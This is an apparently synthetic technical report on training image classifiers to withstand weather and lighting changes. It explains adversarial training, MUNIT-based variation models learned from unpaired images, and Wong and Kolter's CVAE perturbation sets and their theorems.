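# Training image classifiers against learned models of weather and lighting

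## How weather and lighting cause misclassification, and the methods this approach builds on

Two photographs of the same traffic sign, one taken in sunshine and the other in a snowstorm, have the same correct label but differ in nearly every pixel. An image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, often gets the second photograph wrong if it was trained on clear daylight pictures. Labelled pictures of every sign in every kind of weather would help, but pictures taken in severe weather are scarce. An alternative is to train a second model that re-renders clear pictures under other conditions, and then, during the classifier's training, to search that model for the conditions the classifier handles worst. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) gave this idea a general mathematical form.

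### How far current models fall

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving photographs and tested them on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. A detector finds and labels the objects in a scene, while a classifier labels the whole picture. They scored the detectors with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds the right objects in roughly the right places. YOLO11m, the best of the five on clear scenes, scored 0.682 on those scenes, 0.688 in fog, 0.517 in rain, 0.516 in snow and 0.317 at night.

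Differences other than weather probably contributed to those drops. The clear and bad-weather photographs come from different datasets, so the cameras and streets also differed, and a fog score higher than the clear score suggests that the two datasets were not equally hard to begin with. The score also gives four object types equal weight, although the night set contained 22 trucks and 2,000 cars. On cars alone, YOLO11m's score fell from 0.831 to 0.652 at night, a serious loss but much smaller than the drop in the average score.

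In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on clear traffic-sign images and tested it on simulated weather. It labelled 57.9% of the signs correctly in the heaviest rain and under 70% in the heaviest snow. The network is tiny by current standards, with four layers and an input size of 32 by 32 pixels.

Larger models withstand some kinds of image degradation better than others. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in text. Strong darkening lowered the average score of nine models on MMBench, a general set of picture questions, by only 1.6 percentage points, while a mild "glass blur" that looks far less damaging lowered it by 8.1. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked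 five small vision-language models to identify a marked object. The models' accuracy had lost half its margin over guessing by the time visibility fell to between 12 and 16 metres. At about 2 metres they did no better than guessing, yet four of the five still had an average confidence of 0.68 to 0.84. Most of the scene is invisible at that point, so the high confidence is more of a fault than the wrong answers.

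### Ordinary training and distribution shift

A classifier contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written w. Given an image x it returns a probability for each class. The loss, loss(x, y; w), is a single number that is large when the classifier gives the true label y a low probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for weights that make the average loss small:

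min_w E[ loss(x, y; w) ]

E stands for the average over image and label pairs from some distribution, which in practice is the average over the training images as they are. Images that the distribution never produces do not affect the result. Suppose the training set holds only daylight pictures, and two settings of the weights give the same outputs on all of them but different outputs on pictures of snow. Their average loss is the same, so minimising it does not favour the setting that works in snow. Distribution shift means that a classifier is used on images from a different distribution than the one it was trained on.

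### Norm-bounded adversarial training

The best-known method for making classifiers more robust deals with another kind of change. In the 2010s researchers found that they could add noise to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, and make a classifier return the wrong label. Norm-bounded adversarial training exposes the classifier to such pictures while it learns:

min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y; w) ]

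The inner maximisation in this expression searches for the change δ to a training image that gives the classifier its highest loss. δ has one entry for every pixel value, and its size, measured by the norm ‖δ‖, may not exceed the budget ε. Under the most common norm, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on these worst-case images. Training has to alternate between the two because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. If ε is zero, the image cannot change and the expression reduces to ordinary training.

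Nobody solves the inner half exactly; researchers usually approximate it with a few projected gradient steps (PGD). Each step moves δ in a direction that raises the loss, then pulls it back inside the budget. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used ten steps and a budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

The darkening at dusk is too large for such a budget. If no pixel value moves by more than 8, the average over the whole image cannot move by more than 8 either. Robey and colleagues sorted photographs of house numbers by average pixel value, counting those below 60 as dark and those above 180 as bright. Moving from the bright group to the dark group requires the average to drop by more than 120 levels, which is more than fifteen times the budget. Snow can change individual pixels even more. A white flake near 255 in front of a dark patch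 at 40 raises the pixel values there by more than 200.

Raising ε to 120 would let the inner maximisation move every pixel value between 8 and 247 to the same mid-grey, so the classifier could be trained to label images in which the sign is no longer visible. A pixel budget limits how much an image changes but does not ensure that its label still applies. The traffic-sign results fit this argument. In the heaviest rain, the classifier that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained with the 8/255 budget scored 54.0%, slightly below the 57.9% of ordinary training.

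### Replacing pixel noise with a variation model

Robey and colleagues kept both halves of the problem and replaced the sum x + δ with a function:

min_w E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

The variation model G takes an image x and returns the same scene under other conditions. The nuisance parameter δ is now a short vector that sets those conditions, such as the amount of snow or darkness. It is called a "nuisance" because changing it should not change the label. The nuisance space Δ is the set of values of δ that the search may use. The perturbation set of x is the set of all images that G can make from x with δ in Δ.

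Norm-bounded pixel noise is the special case where G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ contains every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A weather model gives a perturbation set with a very different shape. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the norm-bounded search covers a small region in 3,072 dimensions. A weather model whose δ has only a few numbers covers a surface with only that many dimensions, but the surface can extend far from the original image, for example to the same scene in a blizzard.

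The formula does not guarantee that a transformed image keeps its label. That now depends on G and Δ, and if the model can cover a sign completely in snow, the problem of the grey square returns. A milder version of this mistake occurred in early work on traffic signs. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, added mirrored and upside-down signs to the training images, and recognition got worse by 6.78%. They attributed this mainly to the asymmetry of the signs. For example, a mirrored "no left turn" sign looks like "no right turn".

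### Variation models written by hand

Some variation models can be written in a line or two. Rotation is G(x, δ) = R(δ)x, where R(δ) rotates the image by the angle δ and Δ is a range of angles. Robey and colleagues also give a model that changes the background colour of handwritten digits, which are light strokes on black. In this model, δ is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and G replaces every pixel whose value is 12 or less with that colour.

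Fog is a borderline case. Robey and colleagues wrote that there are no analytic models for changing the weather in an image, which seems too strong. Fauzan and Surya made their fog with a standard formula from atmospheric optics, the Koschmieder model:

I = J·e^(−βz) + A·(1 − e^(−βz)), with β = 3.912 / V

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, z its distance from the camera in metres, A the brightness of the fog and V the visibility in metres. At a visibility of 50 metres, about 34% of the light from a point 13.8 metres away reaches the camera, and the rest of the point's brightness comes from the fog. V could serve directly as δ, but z is harder to obtain because an ordinary photograph does not record distance. Fauzan and Surya had to estimate z with another neural network.

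Falling snow has no comparably compact formula. Flakes at different distances hide different parts of the sign, snow settles on some surfaces and not on others, and the light changes. Programmers can write a snow effect, but they have to decide by hand what snow looks like. The alternative is to learn G from photographs.

### Generative models and latent spaces

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling the ones it trained on. Many such models turn vectors into images, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. Each vector is usually much shorter than the image's list of pixel values. Nearby vectors tend to give similar images, so a small step might make a scene a little darker instead of adding noise to it.

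An autoencoder uses an encoder to compress an image into a latent vector and a decoder to rebuild the image from that vector. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator and a discriminator together. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting with pure noise and denoising it step by step.

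To build a weather model, one can split the latent description into a part for the scene and a part for the conditions, then hold the scene part fixed and use the conditions part as δ. The network can learn this split from two collections of photographs, one per condition, even if they show different scenes. One can then search for the hardest δ by trying random values or by following the gradient of the loss back through the network.

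### The test sets

Most of the weather experiments use CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images. Temel and colleagues built it from street video from Belgium and scenes from the Unreal Engine 4 game engine, then added the bad conditions with Adobe After Effects, a visual-effects program. The set has 14 sign classes and 12 challenge types, including snow, rain, haze and darkening, but also blur, dirty lenses and transmission errors. Each type has five severity levels, with 3,334 real-scene test images per level, and level 0 means no added condition.

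The levels are not comparable across conditions. Simulated rain covers much of the picture even at level 1, so most of the early classifiers lost more accuracy on that first step than on any later one. Darkening can change pixel values by a large amount, but it lowered their accuracy by a few percent at most, because they rescaled the brightness of each image before classifying it.

ImageNet-C applies scripted corruptions, including snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast, at five levels of severity to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Researchers still use it. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large general-purpose image model, includes ImageNet-C results in its comparison of recent models. The benchmark's fog is a fractal haze that does not thicken with distance, and Fauzan and Surya calculated that levels 1 to 5 correspond to visibilities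 of only 55 to 110 metres. Level 5 is the strongest fog in the benchmark, but much thicker fog exists.

The other two collections contain real variation in light. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark, has 51,839 images in 43 classes (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*). Robey and colleagues split both into subsets by brightness, the mean pixel value, and by contrast, the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. They chose the thresholds by eye. For GTSRB, low brightness is below 40 and high brightness is above 170. The GTSRB cameras filmed in daytime, so its dark images probably show shade or underexposure rather than night.

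In these four collections, software made all the graded snow, rain, haze and fog, and only the differences in brightness and contrast in SVHN and GTSRB come from the camera. A generator that learns "snow" from CURE-TSR therefore learns to imitate a visual effect, and gains on that snow may not carry over to real snow.

Several experiments use AugMix, a hand-written augmentation method, as a baseline. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training image and, in its original form, also trains the classifier to give consistent predictions across them. The alterations are generic image edits that were not designed to look like snow or rain.

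Most of the results are given as accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has searched the perturbation set for a change that causes an error. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. In the heaviest simulated rain, the ordinary classifier of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues was right 57.9% of the time and had an ECE above 30%.

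## Learning a weather or lighting generator from unpaired images

Robey and colleagues learn G from two separate collections of images. Domain A holds images without the condition, such as signs in sunshine, and domain B holds images with it, such as signs in snow. The images need neither labels nor a matching image in the other domain. They train G first and leave it unchanged while the classifier trains. The most direct way to learn G would be from pairs of photographs showing the same sign from the same spot, one in clear weather and one in snow. Such pairs exist for some changes of lighting, but for snow a photographer would have to return to every sign in a snowstorm and hope nothing else had changed.

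### The statistical aim

Without pairs, nobody can compare a single output of G with the right answer. It is only possible to compare outputs in bulk: the snowy images that G makes should, as a collection, look like the snowy images in B. Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of images in the two domains, and let P_Δ be a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, from which to draw δ. The aim is then

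P_B = G#(P_A × P_Δ)

The right-hand side, called a push-forward, is the distribution of G(x, δ) for an image x drawn from P_A and a δ drawn independently from P_Δ. If a third of the images in B show a dusting of snow and the rest show a blizzard, G has to produce dustings and blizzards in the same proportions.

A real network will meet this condition only approximately, so the training looks for the weights θ of G that come closest:

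θ* = argmin_θ d(P_B, G_θ#(P_A × P_Δ))

Here d is a distance between two distributions. Robey and colleagues mention the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance as possible choices.

The condition limits G to producing images like those in domain B. In one experiment on CURE-TSR, domain B contained only images of severity level 2, so a generator that met the condition exactly would never produce level 5 snow.

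A more serious problem is that the condition does not connect the output to the input. Suppose G ignored x and used δ to pick a snowy sign at random. Its outputs could match P_B perfectly, but a classifier would train on snowy "no entry" signs with the label "stop". *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) calls a mapping that only has to match distributions "highly under-constrained". Learning a usable G therefore requires further assumptions about what should stay the same.

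### Separating content from style

Robey and colleagues take those assumptions from MUNIT, an image translation method that Huang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018). Robey and colleagues note that other architectures would also work, and that they used only one for simplicity.

MUNIT assumes that two codes determine every image. The content code c describes the spatial structure of the scene, and both domains share one space of content codes. The style code s describes how that structure is rendered, and each domain has its own space of style codes. A clear image and a snowy image of the same scene would then be

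x_A = Dec_A(c, s_A) and x_B = Dec_B(c, s_B)

where Dec_A and Dec_B are the decoders of the two domains. MUNIT also assumes that an encoder can recover both codes from the image. This is hard to believe for a real blizzard, since no encoder can recover the design of a sign that the snow has covered.

Each domain has a content encoder C, a style encoder S, a decoder Dec and a discriminator D. Content and style stay separate in large part because of how these networks are designed.

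The content encoder shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction and produces 256 feature maps, each a grid of numbers recording where some visual pattern occurs. A 32 by 32 image has 3,072 values, while its content code has 256 maps of 8 by 8, or 16,384 values, so the code is large enough to hold everything in the image, including the weather. Instance normalisation removes much of the style by subtracting each map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation after each convolutional layer. A change in overall brightness or contrast mostly affects those two quantities.

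The style encoder leaves out this normalisation. It averages each feature map over the whole image and reduces the averages to eight numbers. Averaging discards position, so these numbers cannot easily store the drawing on a sign.

The decoder starts from the content code. A small network turns the style code into a scale γ and a shift β for each feature map z, and the decoder applies them in a step called adaptive instance normalisation:

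AdaIN(z, γ, β) = γ · (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + β

μ(z) and σ(z) are the map's mean and standard deviation. Because γ and β are the same at every position in the map, the style code can darken the whole picture or strengthen a speckled pattern everywhere, but it has no direct way to put one snowflake in one corner. This probably suits lighting and haze better than falling snow.

None of this guarantees a clean separation of content and style. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2020) describes MUNIT as placing no strict constraints on its codes, relying instead on the design of the networks and the choice of training images.

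### The losses

Training uses four kinds of loss. The formulas below are for translation from A to B, and exchanging A and B gives the losses for the other direction. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. In each formula, c_A = C_A(x_A) is the content code of a clear image, and δ is a random style code for domain B, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance.

**Image reconstruction** compares an image with the result of encoding and decoding it within its own domain:

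L_x^A = E ‖Dec_A(C_A(x_A), S_A(x_A)) − x_A‖₁

It prevents the two codes from losing information about the image. Without it, the encoders could omit the sign's shape, and the decoder would have to generate one without that information.

**Content reconstruction** translates a clear image into snow, encodes the result and compares the content codes:

L_c^A = E ‖C_B(Dec_B(c_A, δ)) − c_A‖₁

This term rules out a decoder that ignores its input and returns a random snowy sign. It also penalises snow that hides the sign, because the encoder cannot recover the content from such an image. This penalty helps preserve labels, but it may also make the generated blizzards milder than real ones.

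**Style reconstruction** does the same for the random style code:

L_s^B = E ‖S_B(Dec_B(c_A, δ)) − δ‖₁

It prevents the decoder from ignoring δ. If every δ gave the same snowfall, the style encoder could not recover δ from the generated image.

**The adversarial loss** compares generated snowy images with those in B:

L_GAN^B = E[log(1 − D_B(Dec_B(c_A, δ)))] + E[log D_B(x_B)]

The discriminator D_B estimates the probability that an image is a real member of B. Training adjusts D_B to increase this expression and adjusts the encoders and decoders to decrease it. The term prevents outputs that keep the sign but do not look like images from B.

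The adversarial loss also serves as the distance d in the statistical aim. With the best possible discriminator, the loss equals 2·JSD − log 4, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. In practice, the loss tracks this divergence less closely, because no discriminator is perfect and Huang and colleagues trained with a squared-error version of the loss.

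The full objective adds everything up:

min over C, S, Dec; max over D of
L_GAN^A + L_GAN^B + λ_x(L_x^A + L_x^B) + λ_c(L_c^A + L_c^B) + λ_s(L_s^A + L_s^B)

The weights λ set the importance of each reconstruction term. Huang et al. and Robey et al. both used 10 for images and 1 for each code.

Huang and colleagues tested what each reconstruction term contributes by removing one at a time from MUNIT and having the model turn line drawings of shoes into photographs. To measure quality, they showed people a drawing with two outputs, one of them from full MUNIT, and asked which was the more accurate translation. A model's score is the share of answers that favoured it over full MUNIT, so full MUNIT scores 50%. To measure diversity, they calculated how much outputs from the same drawing differ, using a distance based on the features of an image-recognition network. The comparison also included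 CycleGAN, the method of Zhu and colleagues, and BicycleGAN, which needs paired images.

| Model | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full MUNIT | 50.0% | 0.109 |
| MUNIT without image reconstruction | 6.0% | 0.213 |
| MUNIT without content reconstruction | 20.7% | 0.172 |
| MUNIT without style reconstruction | 28.6% | 0.070 |
| CycleGAN | 36.0% | 0.010 |
| CycleGAN with added noise | 29.5% | 0.016 |
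| BicycleGAN, trained on pairs | 56.7% | 0.104 |

Removing image or content reconstruction made the outputs more diverse but much lower in quality. Poor images that have little to do with the drawing can differ from each other in many ways, so a high diversity score is good only if the quality is also high. As expected, removing style reconstruction made many outputs almost identical. On a second task with handbags, diversity fell less, from 0.175 to 0.139.

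### One image through the generator

Take a 32 by 32 photograph x of a stop sign in sunshine. The content encoder for clear images turns it into c = C_A(x), which should hold the octagon, the lettering and the background. The style code of the photograph, S_A(x), describes the sunshine, and the translation throws it away. In its place comes a new random δ, and the decoder for snowy images combines the two. The variation model is therefore

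G(x, δ) = Dec_B(C_A(x), δ)

Drawing δ again gives the same sign in different snow. Robey and colleagues use only the half of MUNIT that turns clear images into snowy ones; the other half is needed only to train MUNIT. One can also take δ from a real photograph by computing S_B(x_B), which should copy the weather of that photograph onto the stop sign. Huang and colleagues did this with the colours of shoes and the coats of cats.

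The length of δ is a design choice. Robey and colleagues found that two numbers were enough for small, simple images such as those in SVHN, and used eight for GTSRB and ImageNet.

The range that Robey and colleagues use for δ does not match MUNIT's training, which draws δ from an unbounded Gaussian. After training, they restrict δ to a cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1 in one description and between −1 and 1 in another. Only about 5% of draws from an eight-dimensional Gaussian fall inside the larger cube, and about 1 in 5,400 inside the smaller one. So even if G met the push-forward condition exactly, the classifier would receive images from only a small part of the distribution that G had learned. The heaviest snow may well lie outside that part, although nothing in the training determines where it lies.

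### Why one clear image needs many snowy versions

The street in a sunny photo could be shown under a dusting of snow or in a blizzard, so a generator that matches a varied domain B should be able to produce both. The training method in this report also needs that variety, because if G gave only one output for each x, the perturbation set would contain a single image and the inner maximisation would have nothing to search.

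CycleGAN has this limitation. It trains one translator from A to B and another from B to A, and requires that an image translated there and back comes out unchanged. This requirement, called cycle consistency, addresses the problem of random signs, because the second translator could not restore the original sign if the first had discarded its identity. But it also prevents the translation from varying with δ.

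Huang and colleagues prove this for exact cycle consistency. Suppose a translator with some built-in randomness could turn a clear image x into either a dusting of snow x′ or a blizzard x″. Both must translate back to x. Translating x forward again must then always return x′ if we started from x′, and always return x″ if we started from x″. Both can hold only if x′ and x″ are the same image.

In practice, training enforces cycle consistency only approximately, so some variety could survive. Very little did in the shoe experiment, where feeding noise into CycleGAN raised its diversity from 0.010 to 0.016, while MUNIT reached 0.109.

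MUNIT uses a weaker form of cycle consistency, in which translating an image to the other domain and back restores the original if the return translation uses the image's original style code. Images of the same scene with a dusting of snow and in a blizzard can then share one content code and differ only in their style codes.

Huang and colleagues also applied MUNIT to weather and light. It turned one summer street photograph into winter versions with different amounts of snow. They trained another model on 3,253 summer and 2,385 winter photographs of Yosemite, and its outputs varied in lighting. These results are encouraging because the photographs are real, but the outputs shown are selected examples. Nobody measured whether the range of generated snow matched that in the winter photographs.

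### What the two collections must have in common

MUNIT's losses don't refer to weather, so the method tends to treat whatever the two collections share as content and the rest as style, whether or not that split suits the classifier. For example, Huang and colleagues trained MUNIT on pairs of animal collections, such as house cats and big cats, each with four finer categories. From a single house cat, the model produced several kinds of big cat in roughly the same pose, treating pose as content and the kind of animal as style. This was the purpose of the experiment, but the model would be useless for training an animal classifier, because a change in δ would change the correct label.

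The two collections should therefore differ as little as possible except in the condition. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* calls the shared content "a necessary data bias". The collections should contain the same kinds of content in the same proportions. Huang and colleagues prove that when training reaches its optimum, the content codes of the two domains have the same distribution.

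Suppose that half of the traffic signs in A are stop signs and half are speed limits, while 90% of those in B are stop signs. The generated images can match the real snowy ones only if 90% of them show stop signs too, so G has to turn at least 40 of every 100 clear signs from speed limits into stop signs. The classifier would receive those images with the label "speed limit", and a search for high loss would favour them, because a classifier that recognises stop signs will not predict that label.

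Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained CycleGAN to convert one type of brain scan (Flair) into another (T1), using synthetic scans. Half of the Flair scans showed a tumour. They trained eleven models, varying the share of T1 scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. Then they translated 300 unseen scans and used a classifier to detect tumours in the results. The more tumours the T1 training scans contained, the more often the classifier found one. The model trained at 0% removed tumours from scans that had them, and the model trained at 100% added tumours to healthy patients' scans.

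The classifier was only about 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the added and removed tumours are visible in the example images. Cycle consistency did not prevent the errors. Cohen and colleagues point out that a translator can hide information in the translated image that lets it reconstruct the original. They did not test MUNIT, but the reasoning about matched distributions also applies to it.

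They also write that they do not want to discourage the use of these losses for augmenting training data. That exemption seems too broad for model-based training, which gives each generated image the label of its original. If the generator changes the sign, that label is wrong.

Some of Robey and colleagues' datasets satisfy the requirement almost perfectly. In CURE-TSR, software added the snow to existing pictures, so the same signs appear with and without it. For ImageNet, they used the same ten object classes in both domains. Real photographs of snowy and clear roads will rarely match so closely, because snow is more common in some regions than in others and signs differ between regions.

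The brightness splits of GTSRB separate lighting conditions less cleanly, because the mean pixel value depends on the sign as well as on the light. A mostly white sign passes the threshold for "bright" more easily than a mostly blue one, so the dark and bright collections probably contain different mixes of signs. Balancing them would require labels for both collections, and one attraction of the method is that it doesn't need labels.

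Even if the generated collection matches B perfectly, G can give inputs the wrong outputs. If stop signs and yield signs are equally common in both domains, for example, the encoder for clear images could give stop signs one content code and yield signs another, while the encoder for snowy images swapped the two codes. G would then turn every stop sign into a snowy yield sign and every yield sign into a snowy stop sign. Encoding and decoding would still reproduce each image, and the generated collection would still match B, so every loss in the objective could be as low as for the correct generator.

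*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) traces this ambiguity to transformations that rearrange the images of a domain without changing their overall distribution. In one example, existing methods used to translate handwritten digits into rotated digits turned some of them into different digits. Snow is likely to be an easier case. It leaves the sign in place, and MUNIT's content code preserves the layout of the image, so keeping the sign should be simpler to learn than exchanging it for another. However, this is only a tendency of the networks, which the losses do not enforce.

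*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) pools images from several domains and uses the pool as both A and B for MUNIT. A and B therefore have the same mix of classes, but δ no longer stands for one chosen condition such as snow. It may cover any difference in appearance within the pool. The paper also reports strong classification results without access to the true G, so a generator can be useful without being perfect.

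### Joining two generators

Conditions often occur together. A data set may contain dim pictures and snowy pictures but few or none that are bright and snowy. Robey and colleagues train one generator for each condition and apply one after the other:

G(x, δ) = G1(G2(x, δ), δ)

If G2 adds snow and G1 raises the brightness, the formula adds snow to the image first and then brightens it. Its main appeal is that neither generator needs training images that show both conditions.

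The formula's weakness is that it uses the same δ in both generators, so choosing the snow also fixes the brightness. Suppose δ is a single number, and that raising it makes G2 produce more snow and G1 produce more light. Heavy snow will then always come with bright light and a dusting with a dimmer scene. The formula cannot produce a dusting in bright light, although each generator can produce its half of that combination. The same restriction applies when δ has eight numbers, because two independent conditions would need sixteen.

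How the model pairs amounts of snow with levels of brightness depends largely on chance during training. MUNIT does not assign meanings to the coordinates of δ, and reversing the sign of a coordinate throughout the networks leaves all the losses unchanged. One training run could therefore pair heavy snow with bright light and another with dim light. A search over δ might miss the hardest combination because the perturbation set does not contain it.

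Separate parameters would solve this:

G(x, δ₁, δ₂) = G1(G2(x, δ₂), δ₁)

The two generators would need no retraining, but the search would have to cover twice as many dimensions. Even with separate parameters, G1 would still receive images unlike those it trained on. If G1 learned to brighten pictures without snow, its content encoder was never trained to represent snow, and it may blur the flakes or treat them as part of the sign.

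## Learning a set of lighting changes from paired images

MUNIT's training compares its outputs only with images of other scenes, so its losses allow a stop sign to become a yield sign. With two photographs of the same scene under different conditions, training can compare each output with the image it should have produced and penalize such changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learned a variation model from such pairs at about the same time as Robey and colleagues learned one without pairs. Wong and Kolter also proposed two tests of a learned perturbation set's quality and proved that training their kind of generator works towards passing both.

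### The conditional variational autoencoder

Each training pair consists of an image x and an image x̃ of the same thing after a change in conditions. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) gives x to each of its networks, so its code only needs to describe the change, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's code would have to describe all of x̃. Autoencoders of this family often produce blurry images, but Wong and Kolter argue that theirs avoids this because it doesn't have to rebuild the whole picture.

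The encoder receives both images and returns a range of codes z that could describe the change from x to x̃. The prior network receives only x and returns the range of codes to expect when x̃ is unknown. The decoder receives x and a code, and returns an image g(z, x). Each of the three networks defines a Gaussian distribution:

encoder: q(z | x̃, x) = N(μ(x̃, x), σ²(x̃, x))

prior: p(z | x) = N(μ(x), σ²(x))

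decoder: p(x̃ | z, x) = N(g(z, x), I)

μ is the centre of a distribution and σ its width in each coordinate. The decoder's distribution has g(z, x) at its centre and a variance of 1 for every pixel value, so x̃ has a high probability if the decoder's image is close to it.

Suppose x shows a room with light from the left and x̃ shows it with light from the right. During training, the encoder takes both images and returns codes for "light from the right", and the decoder learns to produce x̃ from x and one of those codes. After training, one can make images of a new room without the encoder by picking a code from the prior's range and decoding it together with an image of that room.

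Ideally, training would maximise log p(x̃ | x), the log probability of the real second image given the first. Computing it would mean averaging over every possible code, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E_q[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces x̃ from the encoder's codes. Apart from a constant, it is minus half the squared pixel error. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every pair a code far from the prior's range, and the decoder would not learn to produce meaningful images from codes within that range.

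Wong and Kolter multiplied the KL divergence by a weight that rose during training, to 1 for lighting changes but only to 0.01 for image corruptions. With a weight of 0.01, the objective is no longer a true lower bound, and it favours accurate reconstructions over compact codes.

### From the decoder to a perturbation set

The prior's centre and width differ from image to image. To get one nuisance space for all images, Wong and Kolter measure each code from the prior's centre, in units of the prior's width. With δ for this rescaled code, the variation model and the perturbation set are

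G(x, δ) = g(μ(x) + σ(x)·δ, x)

S(x) = { G(x, δ) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

The nuisance space Δ is a ball of radius ε in latent space, where a short step can change every pixel. In norm-bounded adversarial training, ε instead limits the change in pixel values. For random sampling, Wong and Kolter draw δ from a unit Gaussian cut off at radius ε.

A set that a neural network has learned may lack real conditions or contain impossible ones. The **necessary subset property** concerns missing conditions. A perturbation set has this property for a pair (x, x̃), with approximation error η, if

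min_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} d(G(x, δ), x̃) ≤ η

where d is a distance between images, such as the mean squared pixel difference. In words, some code in the ball must reproduce the real change closely. To find that code, Wong and Kolter start from the encoder's answer and take 50 projected gradient steps that reduce the difference from x̃.

A set that contained every possible image would pass this test with no error at all. The **sufficient likelihood property** therefore concerns typical draws:

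E_δ[ p(x̃ | G(x, δ)) ] ≥ c

The average is over random δ from the cut-off Gaussian, p is the decoder's Gaussian density around G(x, δ), and c is the level the average must reach. This condition means that real changes must be probable under the model as a whole. In practice, Wong and Kolter report the average squared error of random draws, because a low average error implies a high likelihood.

That average can be lower for a worse generator. A generator that perfectly reproduced the real variety of lighting would have twice the average error of one that always returned the mean of all the lightings, because its draws would usually show a different lighting from the one in x̃. A low value is a good sign only if the set also has the necessary subset property.

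In a tutorial, Wong and Kolter (2020) apply both tests to one photograph of a frog with 12 corrupted versions. The best codes reproduced the corrupted versions with a mean squared error below 0.002, while random codes averaged 0.017. In the full experiments, on test pairs not used in training, the best codes had an error of 0.005 for image corruptions and 0.006 for lighting, compared with 0.029 and 0.049 for random codes.

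If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 18 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Wong and Kolter reason that the worst loss over the set bounds the worst loss on the real images it contains. But the set contains only approximations of those images, and a classifier can label an approximation correctly and still mislabel the original. Adversarial pixel noise changes a classifier's answer with much smaller, though carefully chosen, differences.

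### What the theorems prove

Both theorems assume that training has already reached a certain quality on the given pair. Let e be an upper bound on the squared error, summed over pixels and averaged over the encoder's codes. Let K_i/2 be an upper bound on the KL divergence in latent coordinate i. For α between 0 and 1, let r be the radius of a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of a unit Gaussian's probability.

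Theorem 1 concerns the necessary subset property. It states that some δ satisfies both

‖δ‖₂ ≤ B·r + √(ΣK_i) and ‖G(x, δ) − x̃‖₂² ≤ e / (1 − α)

B is at least 1 and depends on the K_i. The proof first shows that at least one code within distance r of the encoder's centre has an error of at most e/(1 − α). If every code in that range had a larger error, those codes alone would push the average above e. The proof then converts this code's distance from the encoder's centre into a distance from the prior's centre. The KL divergence limits both the gap between the two centres, which adds √(ΣK_i), and the ratio of the two widths, which gives B.

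With α at one half, the theorem guarantees a code whose error is at most twice the encoder's average, but that code may lie outside the ball in use. The lighting generator's code has 256 numbers, and a ball that holds half of a 256-dimensional Gaussian has a radius of about 16. The measured KL divergence averages 65.8, which adds at least 11 to the radius the theorem requires. For a typical pair, the theorem therefore guarantees a good code only within a radius of 27 or more, while Wong and Kolter used a radius of 17. The measured error of 0.006 is better evidence for the lighting set than the theorem is.

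Wong and Kolter also show that as e and all the K_i approach their ideal values, the bound on the error falls to zero and the required radius falls to r. They concede that real networks may never reach those values. No network can reach them when a scene has several possible lightings, because if every K_i were zero, the code would carry no information about x̃ and the decoder could not determine which lighting to reproduce.

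Theorem 2 concerns sufficient likelihood and bounds the average over random draws within radius r:

E_δ[ ‖G(x, δ) − x̃‖₂² ] ≤ H · e / (1 − α)

The extra factor H grows exponentially with the K_i and r. It is needed because training measures the decoder's error on codes from the encoder, while the theorem is about codes from the prior. Some codes are common under the prior but very rare under the encoder, so the decoder could make large errors on them without raising e much. The proof therefore multiplies the error by the largest ratio between the two densities inside the ball.

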